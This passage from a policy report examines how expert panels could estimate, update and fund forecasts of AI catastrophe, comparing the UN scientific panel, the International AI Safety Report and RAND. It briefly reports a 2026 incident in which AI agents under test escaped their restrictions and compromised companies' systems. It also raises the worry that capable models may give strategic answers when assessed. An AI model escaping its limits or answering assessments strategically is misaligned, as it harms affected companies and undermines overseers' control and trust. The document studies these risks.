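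Changing a question's wording needs a different check. If there are hundreds of respondents, the organisers can give each version to a random half. A panel of six is too small to split this way, because chance differences between the two groups would outweigh any effect of the wording. Each expert should answer the old question and then the new one in the same session. The second answer won't be independent of the first, but news and new members can't explain any difference between them.

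An unchanged forecast can also hide a change in the panel's view, because the period it covers shortens as the deadline approaches. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the panel gives a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2040, and thinks the risk is the same every year. If no catastrophe has happened by the start of 2030, only 11 of the 14 years remain, and the same view implies a probability of 1 − 0.95^(11/14), or about 4 per cent. A panel that still says 5 per cent has raised its estimate of the yearly risk by about 27 per cent. The team should therefore publish the new forecast alongside the probability that the old one implies for the remaining period.

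People also give slightly different answers when nothing has changed. The team could measure this by asking the experts the same question again after two weeks with no important news. If their answers typically move by half a percentage point, the rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent in the table means very little.

### A possible schedule

For AI catastrophe, it seems best to combine fixed dates with triggers:

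| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every three months | The standing pool answers calibration questions, and the integrators compare recent news with each expert's list of what would change their estimate |
| Every six months | Specialists revise component estimates for which there is new evidence |
| Every year | The panel gives new overall probabilities after a workshop, two members change, and reviewers follow the whole process |
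| Every three years | A new team reconsiders the questions, evidence file and method, and late reviewers examine the result |
| After a trigger | Reviewers decide within two weeks whether the estimate still stands; if it doesn't, the panel revises it within three months |

Components need more frequent revision because a new model can quickly change things such as how often a monitoring system fails. The overall probability also depends on things that change much more slowly, such as how governments respond to accidents. Asking experts to estimate it every month would probably record more noise than learning, and they would soon tire of writing full rationales. Updating it yearly would also let them use the evidence reviews in the main reports of the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report, which come out about once a year.

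The three-year review is meant to find outdated questions. By then, for example, the definition of a general-purpose AI system may no longer fit the technology. The new team should ask the old and new questions side by side once, then drop the old ones.

Each estimate should also have an expiry date, perhaps 15 months after publication, which leaves three months for a late update. A regulator who wants to use the estimate after it expires would have to explain why it still holds. If reviewers suspend an estimate after a trigger, the regulator should keep existing safeguards in place in the meantime, because a delayed update is not evidence that the risk has fallen.

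## Do existing AI panels and assessments meet these requirements?

No existing panel or assessment meets all seven requirements. The three that come closest are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), the International AI Safety Report, and a 2024 assessment of catastrophic risks that RAND, a research institute, carried out for the US government. All three review evidence about the dangers of AI, but none has published a probability of catastrophe elicited from its own experts.

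### The climate panel as a model

Proposals for an international scientific body on AI usually use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a starting point. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory group proposed a scientific panel. The group wanted it modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). An Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested giving industry and civil society their own councils, separate from the experts, and limiting how many people with industry ties could join each working group.

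The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published studies, and they attach fixed meanings to the words they use for probability:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An AI panel could immediately adopt a likelihood scale like the IPCC's. Without one, people's interpretations of "likely" can differ by four orders of magnitude, as Morgan found with the EPA's science advisers. But the IPCC's scale is too coarse for AI catastrophe, which would need several more steps below 1 per cent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.0001 per cent by 2030 and 0.38 per cent by 2100. Both figures are "exceptionally unlikely"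 on the IPCC's scale, although the second is 3,800 times the first.

IPCC authors also rate their confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This would suit AI risk assessments too, since a panel could call an event very unlikely and add that it had little confidence in that judgement.

Government approval is a worse fit. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, but each one takes six to seven years. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, six years would bring roughly ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase.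 Approval would also let governments competing over AI negotiate the wording of a risk estimate. It makes more sense for governments to have a say in the questions, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

### How the UN chose its experts

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended 40. The selection criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender, with no more than two members of any nationality.

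The Assembly no longer agreed when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, voting 117 to 2 with the United States against. Inquirer reports that the American representative objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

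The NRC wants an elicitation panel to represent the range of views in the technical community, but the UN's selection criteria don't consider what candidates think about the danger. This is an important gap, because forty people from five regions may or may not include every serious school of thought on loss of control. The UN could find out by asking members for their views in confidence and comparing the answers with the large surveys of AI researchers.

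The UN Panel has forty members, which is far too many for a workshop but about right for a standing pool from which to draw six proponent experts. The panel may also set up working groups. Its terms of office are less suitable because all the members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara. Unless the General Assembly reappoints some of them, the whole panel will change at once, and any estimates it had made would be hard to compare with later ones.

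The UN Panel also had to invent its own procedures. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to settle the rules on conflicts of interest, review and disagreement, and are free to adopt much of the regulators' guidance.

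### Declarations that the public cannot see

UN Panel members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. But *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no declarations of individual members' interests when the panel published its first report. Disclosure to the UN may help its officials manage conflicts, but it doesn't let anyone else judge whether they have. The NRC staff recommend that each expert disclose their interests publicly.

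The members' jobs, at least, are known. According to Oweke, four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The EU's scientific panel on AI bars employees of AI providers. A few company scientists may do more good than harm on a UN panel that only reviews research, because they know how developers build and test AI systems. If the panel started estimating the probability of catastrophe, the company scientists should supply evidence and leave the estimates to others.

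Funding raises a similar problem. The UN Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy, for financial and in-kind contributions but, as Tucker and colleagues point out, gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this isn't evidence of improper influence. Such interests are hard to avoid. The Omidyar Network has also funded the website that published their article, and Dignum sat on the advisory group that proposed the panel. Both facts appear beside the article, so readers can take them into account.

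The issue became more pressing in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The declarations themselves would be more useful than an acknowledgement that conflicts exist, because they would show how large each interest is and which subjects it affects.

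According to Tucker and colleagues, IPCC experts disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee. That would not be enough for an AI panel. The European Medicines Agency is the better model because it publishes each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database.

### The July report

The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report covers topics from crop forecasting to chatbots' effects on children, so catastrophe takes up only a small part of it. It expresses "a broad consensus" among the members, but no member has to endorse every point.

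The report contains no probability of catastrophe. Its executive summary states that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the chapter on AI agents, the panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. That could mean a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 5 to 20 per cent. At the launch, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). His statement would be true whether the chance was one in a million or one in two.

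The report also sets no threshold or time horizon for catastrophe. It sorts possible AI developments into short, medium and long term without giving years for any of them. It lists "self-improving agents" under the long term, for example, so even someone who knew the whole future couldn't say whether they arrived in that period.

The panel does use elicited numbers when it discusses economics. It cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters estimated American productivity growth. The median estimate was about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, rising to 1.9 or 2 per cent if AI progress is rapid. The main text describes the 1.2 per cent as AI's contribution, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth, which would include improvements unrelated to AI. This slip shows how easily a number's definition can be lost in a summary. The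 passage also shows that the panel is willing to report other people's elicitations. It did not report the published estimates of AI catastrophe, though it could have done so in the same way, with their different thresholds and dates.

The report also gives no individual rationales. The panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreements, but readers can't find out which members think loss of control is likely, or why others don't. Tucker and colleagues criticize the report for understating disagreement and ask for competing views to be presented side by side, in calibrated language. In an expert elicitation, the disagreement would be one of the main results.

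The report describes no outside review. It describes itself as a starting point for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of the consultation was still to come. Yet in a United Nations press release, the official who coordinates the panel's secretariat called some of its findings "independently verified". The panel does seem well protected from pressure within the UN, since the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings, and the panel's drafting staff answer to it on content.

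The UN Panel omits military uses of AI because its founding resolution limits it to non-military ones. The panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse as well, to the extent that it concerns the military. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's false warning could kill millions and still fall outside the mandate. Any probability the panel gave would cover only part of the risk from AI, and the panel would have to say so prominently.

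### The September brief on loss of control

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is much closer to the subject of catastrophe. It concerns an incident between May and July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI got past their restrictions and compromised parts of two companies' computer systems without anyone directing the individual steps.

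According to the UN's summary, the brief "does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control". The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This warning is sensible because people easily mistake a missing estimate for a low one. Because the panel gave no estimate, its members had nothing to write individual rationales about.

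Even so, the brief supplies some of what an elicitation would need. Under its definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt it. An elicitation team would still have to specify how many failures make control unreliable and what makes a loss of control severe. Bengio names three conditions that came together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Experts could estimate each of these for a specified kind of system and date. The incident also gives them a real case to reason from. It shows that the three conditions can occur together, but not how often they will or how much harm more capable agents would cause.

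The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel published it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to keep earlier versions available when it updates the text. Keeping earlier versions available is a good practice for an elicitation to copy, because it lets readers see what changed. However, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes, and this one dealt with an incident that had ended only two months before.

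### The International AI Safety Report and RAND

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, is older than the UN Panel. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, it began as an interim report for the British government, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, before an AI summit in France. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and a panel of advisers nominated by governments comments on drafts.

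The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, so it is much more useful on catastrophe than the UN Panel's first report. But it too describes likelihood in words. According to the 2025 edition, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some see it as "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*). Reporting this disagreement is more honest than presenting a consensus would be, but a regulator can't learn from it how many experts hold each view, what probability they have in mind, or over what period. The 2026 edition did not put a probability on loss of control either.

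The two bodies are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel's July report repeatedly cites the 2026 edition, including for the claim that companies control most of the evidence about their models' safety. Policymakers should therefore not treat a conclusion that appears in both as two independent findings.

RAND's assessment had a legal basis better suited to elicitation. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to report expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible and credible, of the likelihood of each main threat. RAND's resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

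The researchers could draw on physical records for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but had nothing comparable for AI. They treated AI largely as something that could make the other threats worse, and gave no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe, although Congress had asked for something close to an elicited probability with a time horizon. The words "feasible and credible" gave them a legitimate reason to leave it out, and they may well have been right that a review of existing studies couldn't support a figure. But the law asks for a new report only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

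### Scores against the seven requirements

| Requirement | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | RAND, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Yes: 40 members for three years | Partly: same chair, changing contributors | No |
| Disclosed conflicts of interest | Partly: members declare interests to the UN, but the July report included no declarations | Partly: contributors' affiliations are public | Partly: authors and sponsor are public |
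| Outcomes and horizons fixed in advance | No | No | Partly: the law set a 30-year horizon |
| Calibration questions | No | No | No |
| Written rationales for individual estimates | No | No | No |
| Independent review | No outside review described in July | Partly: outside experts comment on drafts | Partly: RAND reviews its studies before publication |
| Regular updating | Yes: yearly, with briefs in between | Yes: roughly yearly, with short updates | Every ten years |

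The UN Panel scores best on having a standing panel, a criterion regulators don't ask for, and fails on written rationales, the criterion with the firmest support in regulatory guidance. None of these bodies was set up to run elicitations, and an evidence review that states no probabilities doesn't need calibration questions. The low scores matter only if someone presents the reviews as risk assessments that could justify a licensing decision, which none of them can do yet.

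Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The UN Panel could publish its members' declarations, invite outside reviewers for its next annual report and define what it means by "catastrophic" without eliciting any probabilities. According to the Panel's web page for the July report, the next report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, so there is time at least to publish the declarations and define the term.

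### Should the UN Panel elicit probabilities?

The most obvious obstacle is the UN Panel's mandate, which is to synthesise and analyse existing research, whereas an elicitation produces new judgements. A generous reading of the mandate might allow an elicitation, since the panel may form working groups and consult outside experts. But governments that dislike the result could easily object that the panel had exceeded its mandate, and the United States already opposes the panel.

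If the panel gave numerical estimates, the choice of members would also matter more, because a few new appointments could noticeably shift the average. Governments would soon start asking what nominees thought about catastrophe. A state that wanted strict rules could push for worried experts, and one with large AI companies could push for unworried ones, until the estimate mostly reflected how well each had lobbied.

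Assessments that avoid numbers can also be political. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the July report gives catastrophic risk more attention than the harms of existing systems. They argue that because the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis comes from a considered judgement or from who sits on the panel. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that even the definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" is political, because it leaves out the people who build them. A panel that avoids numbers will still face this kind of criticism, and its critics will find it harder to say exactly what they disagree with.

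Saying nothing about the probability of a catastrophe also has drawbacks. Policymakers who want a figure will find plenty elsewhere. In the AI Impacts surveys, changing the question doubled the median answer, and individual researchers' guesses range from practically zero to 99 per cent. The July report itself warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Governments that have to act before then need some view of the probability. If the most authoritative international body doesn't help them weigh the available estimates, they will probably choose the one that suits their existing policy.

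On balance, the UN Panel should not elicit a headline probability itself, mainly because the fight over its membership could ruin its more useful work of reviewing evidence. But it should review the estimates that others publish. In a few pages, it could list the main ones with their definitions, dates and response rates, explain why they differ and say how much confidence each deserves. This is ordinary research synthesis, well within the Panel's mandate.

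### A separate technical body

The UN Panel's reviews of other people's estimates would be more useful if some of those estimates came from a proper elicitation. A separate technical body could carry this out. It would maintain the standing pool of experts, run the workshops and calibration questions, and send the UN Panel a full record of individual estimates and rationales. The UN Panel would then assess that record like any other study.

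Climate science already works like this in one important case. Nobody can yet model with confidence how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might collapse. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues published an elicitation of 22 experts on the question, which used Cooke's performance weights. The IPCC had no part in running it. In its 2021 report, the IPCC drew on the results for its high-end projections of sea level, and labelled those projections "low confidence". Policymakers got numbers for a dangerous and poorly understood possibility, along with an independent opinion of how far to trust them. (The ice experts did have physics and satellite data to reason from, as the AI experts would not.)

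A separate technical body could choose experts for their knowledge and range of views without having to balance nationalities, and it could apply stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The UN resolution wouldn't bind it, so it could cover military AI, although the UN Panel might then be unable to discuss that part of the results. Replacing a few members each year would avoid the complete change of membership that the UN Panel faces in 2029.

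A technical body reporting to the UN Panel would create some new problems too. Nobody should belong to both, because they would be reviewing their own judgements. Whoever appointed the body's experts would face the same pressure from governments as the UN would, though a national academy or a group of academies might resist it better than a committee of diplomats. The body would also need access to companies' internal evidence. The UN Panel had to rely on disclosures and METR's investigation for its September brief, and a body that reports to it would have no greater power to demand records.

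Current proposals would not clearly create a panel that estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three main bills in the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law. As Transformer describes them, they provide for tests of models but not for such a panel. But a regulator with the power to block a release would be the first American body with an obvious use for such an estimate, and evaluators inside the companies could supply much of the evidence.

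On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to take no more than a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). "Independent oversight" could include a technical body that elicits expert judgements, but it could equally mean inspectors or another committee of experts. If governments want an elicitation body, the negotiations over the framework are the best opportunity to settle who appoints its members and what companies have to show them. The resolution that created the UN Panel left the panel's rules of procedure for later, and critics were still faulting the panel for the gaps after its first report came out.

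## What would the process cost, and would it be worth it?

In 2011, the EPA task force estimated that the agency's own expert elicitations cost between $200,000 and $2 million each. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the range today is about $300,000 to $3 million. An elicitation on AI catastrophe would probably fall near the top of that range, because it would need several kinds of expert and some of the evidence is secret.

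### Time and money in past studies

Preparation takes longer than most people would guess. These are the task force's estimates for the stages before anyone gives a judgement:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Define the problem and its scope | 2 |
| Break it into questions | 2–6 |
| Work out what expertise the questions need | 2 |
| Secure the money and hire a contractor | 3–5 |
| Set selection criteria and recruit candidates | 1–3 |
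| Check candidates for conflicts and choose the panel | 1–2 |

These stages take 11 to 20 months if done one after another, although some could overlap. The best economic argument for a standing panel is that it would do most of this work once instead of repeating it for every update.

Large hazard studies have taken even longer. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) describes four studies at the highest of SSHAC's four levels. Each lasted three or four years and used between 8 and 25 experts. An American industry institute chose the next level down for a ground-motion study to avoid the high cost of the top level, but that study also took four years.

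Some of this time was wasted because the top-level studies had short bursts of work separated by long gaps, in which people new to the process could forget a lot. Hanks and colleagues recommend three changes, all of which a panel on AI risk could make: holding the workshops closer together, getting every expert to commit to the full schedule at the start, and compiling the data before the formal process begins.

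New data can cost far more than expert judgement. CPUC, California's utilities regulator, recorded an estimate of $16.73 million for extra seismic studies at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. According to New Times' *Of dollars and dimensions*, the plant's owner, PG&E, later wanted a total of $64 million, mostly for a survey that would blast sound waves into the sea. A regulator short of money will therefore be tempted to ask experts about things that could be measured.

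The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the closest guide to what a permanent international body would cost. It spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and expects to spend 8.8 million in 2026 and 9.8 million in 2027 (IPCC, 2026). Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the panel's operating budget at about $9 million a year. These figures exclude the labour of the researchers who volunteer hundreds of hours to write the reports.

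The IPCC's income is much less secure. Governments contributed only 3.8 million francs in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 the IPCC had received 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. An AI panel would struggle to survive a similar shortfall, because its experts would stop answering calibration questions, leaving gaps in their records. It would need several years' funding in advance, preferably from a government, because having to look for donors would invite the criticism that the UN Panel has faced over its donors.

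### A budget for a standing AI panel

The budget below is for a panel with a pool of 40 experts, six of whom estimate the overall probability each year. Four smaller groups estimate components, such as how often monitoring systems fail. The budget assumes that a day of an expert's time costs $2,000 and each staff member costs $250,000 a year, including overheads.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
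|---|---|---|
| Calibration questions | 40 people, 4 days each | $320,000 |
| Overall probability | 6 people, 25 days each | $300,000 |
| Components | 24 people, 10 days each | $480,000 |
| Independent review | 4 people, 20 days each | $160,000 |
| Resource experts | 10 people, 3 days each | $60,000 |
| Staff | 8 people, including the integrators | $2,000,000 |
| Workshops | 3 meetings of 30 people, at $4,000 a head | $360,000 |
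| Secure handling of company evidence | Computers, premises and checks | $400,000 |
| One update after a serious incident | 80 days of experts' time and a meeting | $280,000 |
| Review of the whole method | $900,000 every three years | $300,000 |
| Contingency | 20% | $932,000 |
| **Total** | | **$5.6 million** |

All these inputs are guesses, and the experts' daily rate is the least certain. Leading AI researchers can earn far more than $2,000 a day. At $5,000 a day, the total would be about $8.3 million. The first year would also cost more, since the staff would have to recruit the pool and build the evidence file from scratch. Still, the process would very likely cost millions of dollars a year, not tens of millions.

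### What the answer could be worth

Information is worth money to a regulator only if it might change a decision. Suppose the regulator is considering a safeguard that costs $10 billion over ten years and halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss during that time. That loss is equivalent to a million deaths at $10 million each, a little less per death than American agencies usually assume.

If *p* is the chance of the loss without the safeguard, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion. This equals its $10 billion cost when *p* is 0.2 per cent, so the safeguard is worth its cost if the risk is higher. If the regulator currently thinks the risk is 1 per cent, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 billion and has a net benefit of $40 billion.

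Now suppose the regulator could ask a panel first, and thinks the panel is equally likely to report 0.1 or 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent.

| Panel's answer | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit of the safeguard | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | −$5 billion | Reject it |
| 1.9% | $95 billion | $85 billion | Adopt it |

With the panel's answer, the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of gaining $85 billion and a 50 per cent chance of gaining nothing, for an average of $42.5 billion. Without it, the regulator would adopt the safeguard and gain $40 billion on average. The answer is worth the difference, $2.5 billion, because half the time it prevents a $5 billion mistake. Ten years of the panel would cost about $56 million, so it would be worth paying for even if it had only a 3 per cent chance of being this useful.

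The calculation assumes that the risk and the cost are spread evenly over the ten years, that money next year is worth as much as money now, and that the safeguard works equally well whatever the risk is. Changing these assumptions would alter the figures but would not weaken the argument much.

But the calculation also assumes that the regulator completely believes the panel, and this assumption matters much more. If the regulator moves only halfway from 1 per cent towards the panel's answer, it ends up at 0.55 or 1.45 per cent. Both are well above 0.2 per cent, so it adopts the safeguard either way and the information is worth nothing. The regulator would have to move about nine tenths of the way to 0.1 per cent before it rejected the safeguard. Moving that far would be unwise, because there is so little evidence behind any overall probability of AI catastrophe.

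The same panel is much more valuable when the decision is close. If the safeguard costs $40 billion, it pays for itself only if the probability is above 0.8 per cent. A regulator that moves its estimate halfway towards the panel's would then reject the safeguard after a low answer and adopt it after a high one. At 0.55 per cent the safeguard would lose $12.5 billion, so avoiding that loss half the time is worth $6.25 billion. A regulator should therefore work out which answers would change its decision before it pays for an elicitation. If the cheap safeguard is the only one on the table, the regulator should probably adopt it without an elicitation and spend the money on something else.

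### The cost of waiting

A year's delay could easily cost more than the panel. In the first example, the $10 billion safeguard is worth $4 billion a year after its cost, and a regulator who waits a year for the panel gives that up. The panel's answer would then improve the decision for only the remaining nine years, a benefit of $2.25 billion, so the regulator would be $1.75 billion worse off than if it had not consulted the panel. A three-year wait, closer to the length of the seismic studies, would forfeit $12 billion.

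The regulator can avoid this by adopting the safeguard now and reconsidering when the panel reports. It then keeps the first year's benefit and still gains the $2.25 billion. That works only if dropping the safeguard saves money. Suppose half the safeguard's cost is spent on buildings and equipment at the start. If the panel then reports 0.1 per cent, the remaining cost and the remaining benefit are both $4.5 billion, so the regulator gains nothing by cancelling.

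Waiting is sometimes right. In the example of the $40 billion safeguard and the regulator who moves halfway, deciding a year later with the panel's answer is worth about $14.6 billion on average, compared with $10 billion for adopting the safeguard immediately and never reconsidering. If most of the $40 billion could not be recovered, it is reasonable to wait a year to avoid an expensive mistake. People who oppose a safeguard will make this argument about every decision.

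Switzerland shows how long the process can take and how a regulator can act in the meantime. In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator asked plant operators for a new earthquake study that fully quantified the uncertainties (ENSI, 2007). The operators ran the study from 2001 to 2004. The regulator thought the range of results was rather large, so the operators began a second project in 2008 to narrow it and submitted the results in December 2013. In 2016, 17 years after its original request, the regulator ordered the plants to use new earthquake assumptions (ENSI, 2016).

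The regulator acted before the 17 years were over. ENSI's *PEGASOS*, a short account of the first study, says the regulator used the 2004 results to improve the plants' earthquake safety while pointing out possible refinements. On 1 April 2011, three weeks after the Fukushima accident began, ENSI told the operators to recheck their plants. swissnuclear, the operators' association, produced interim figures from the data and expert models available on 31 May, more than two years before the second project ended (*Intermediate Hazard Results*, 2011).

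An AI regulator could require the same of its panel. The law could set a date for each decision and require the panel to give its current estimate by then, however incomplete. A company could ask for another round of workshops, but the safeguard would apply while the panel held them.

### Scarce experts and false precision

Society would give up more than the experts' fees, because some of these experts would otherwise be finding ways to make AI safer. The budget above uses about 740 days of their time a year, equivalent to more than three full-time researchers, without counting the three-yearly review. Jackson and colleagues report that a workshop of 22 specialists thought useful estimates need people who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and that such people are especially rare.

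Seismology still has the same problem after decades of practice. Several dozen American scientists know ground motion well, but Hanks and colleagues accept that the first three, five or seven experts a project chooses will be better than the next group. They suggest inviting younger scientists to workshops as observers so that more people learn the method. An AI panel should do this too. It could also save its best researchers for questions that only they can answer, and use resource experts for a few days instead of asking them to join the panel. Fifteen or twenty days a year is still a real loss and a good reason to keep the list of questions short.

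The harm from false precision is harder to estimate. A figure of 1.9 per cent looks as if somebody measured it, and a more complicated risk model can make this worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten inputs has 45. Most current AI risk models assume no correlations, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Extra detail can therefore make a model look better while making its answer depend more on guesses.

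Many decisions need very little precision. In the first example, the regulator should adopt the safeguard whether the risk is 0.5, 2 or 10 per cent. The panel could report only the individual estimates and the fact that nearly all of them are above 0.2 per cent. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a more exact average won't settle whether to adopt the safeguard. The regulator will have to decide how cautious to be, and should say openly that it is making that judgement.

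### Smaller and less quantitative assessments

A regulator with less money or time could run a smaller elicitation. In the lowest-level SSHAC study that Ake and colleagues describe, about two people do the technical work, about two review it, and they have little or no contact with outside experts. Cost and regulatory assurance both rise most between the second level and the third, which adds workshops. A second-level study can also adopt some of the third level's features.

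The latest seismic assessment of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is a recent example of the cheapest kind of process. PG&E (2025) organised it as a lowest-level study and finished it in about seven months, between June 2023 and January 2024. California needed to know whether the plant would require changes if it stayed open longer. Before relying on the result, the state's Independent Peer Review Panel asked for a comprehensive review of all the fault studies in the region since 2015.

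An AI assessment with six experts working 15 days each, two reviewers, three staff for eight months and one meeting of 15 people would cost roughly $800,000 at the prices used above. The NRC's principles apply to projects of any size, so any savings should come from asking fewer questions. Meeting online would save more, but the EPA task force warns that alternatives to face-to-face elicitation usually weaken the protection against bias. It also warns against using results for a more demanding purpose than the one they were designed for. For example, a quick estimate meant to guide research funding could easily be used later in a licensing dispute.

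Eliciting only the components would cost about $3.3 million a year on the same assumptions, with five staff, half the review and one workshop. This saves less than half the budget, because the panel still has to collect evidence, handle secrets and test its experts. But the money goes to questions the experts have a better chance of answering. This approach also suits choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may disagree greatly about the expected damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. They are more doubtful about using such models to show that a system is safe enough, since the models leave out some routes to harm.

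A qualitative assessment would describe the routes to catastrophe, the evidence for each and the points at which a safeguard could interrupt them, without giving probabilities. People who intend to build a quantitative model get some of the model's benefit at this stage, because they have to state their assumptions and discover where evidence is missing. A qualitative assessment may be all a regulator needs if a safeguard is cheap and useful in most scenarios. But it can't show whether the $40 billion safeguard is worth having, because "a serious risk" could mean 0.3 or 3 per cent.

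### AI models as substitute experts

AI models could answer thousands of questions for less than the price of one workshop, and using them wouldn't take human experts away from other safety work. In a September 2026 paper on the open problems in AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants distrusted the idea, but that there was also a strong desire to test it because human experts are scarce and expensive.

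The evidence that AI models can estimate risk is promising but incomplete. Some recent work found that their estimates were highly correlated with those of human experts or with known answers. But a model that always gave ten times the right probability would also be perfectly correlated with the truth, so correlation doesn't establish accuracy. Quarks and colleagues, whom the paper cites, obtained estimates of cybersecurity risk that were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions, but this did not show that the estimates were correct. Selby and colleagues found that models gave useful starting distributions, but that different models disagreed. The models also favoured situations common in their training data, and an unprecedented catastrophe would be very different from those.

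Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also circular, because the regulator relies on the kind of system it is trying to assess. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may recognise when they are part of an assessment and give biased or strategic answers. This matters most for questions about loss of control, since a model with aims of its own might have a reason to make AI systems look safe. It matters much less for a question about how many small businesses pay ransoms.

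Asking many models may not help much. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of them is worth only about 1.1 independent experts. Models from different companies may be less alike, but they are trained on much of the same text.

Policymakers and the public might not accept the models' estimates even if they proved as accurate as people's. A human expert can disclose interests, defend an estimate to other experts and take responsibility for it, which is a large part of what regulators want from elicitation. The workshop paper suggests combining AI estimates with human oversight and using them within a structured process such as Delphi.

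For now, a sensible panel would use AI models mainly to search the evidence, check experts' answers for contradictions and argue for views that none of the experts holds. It could also have the models answer every calibration question alongside the human pool. The questions would all have to be about the future, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. This would cost very little, and after two or three years the panel would know whether to give the models' answers some weight in estimates of components. Good scores would not show whether to trust the models on the probability of catastrophe, and the same is true for people.
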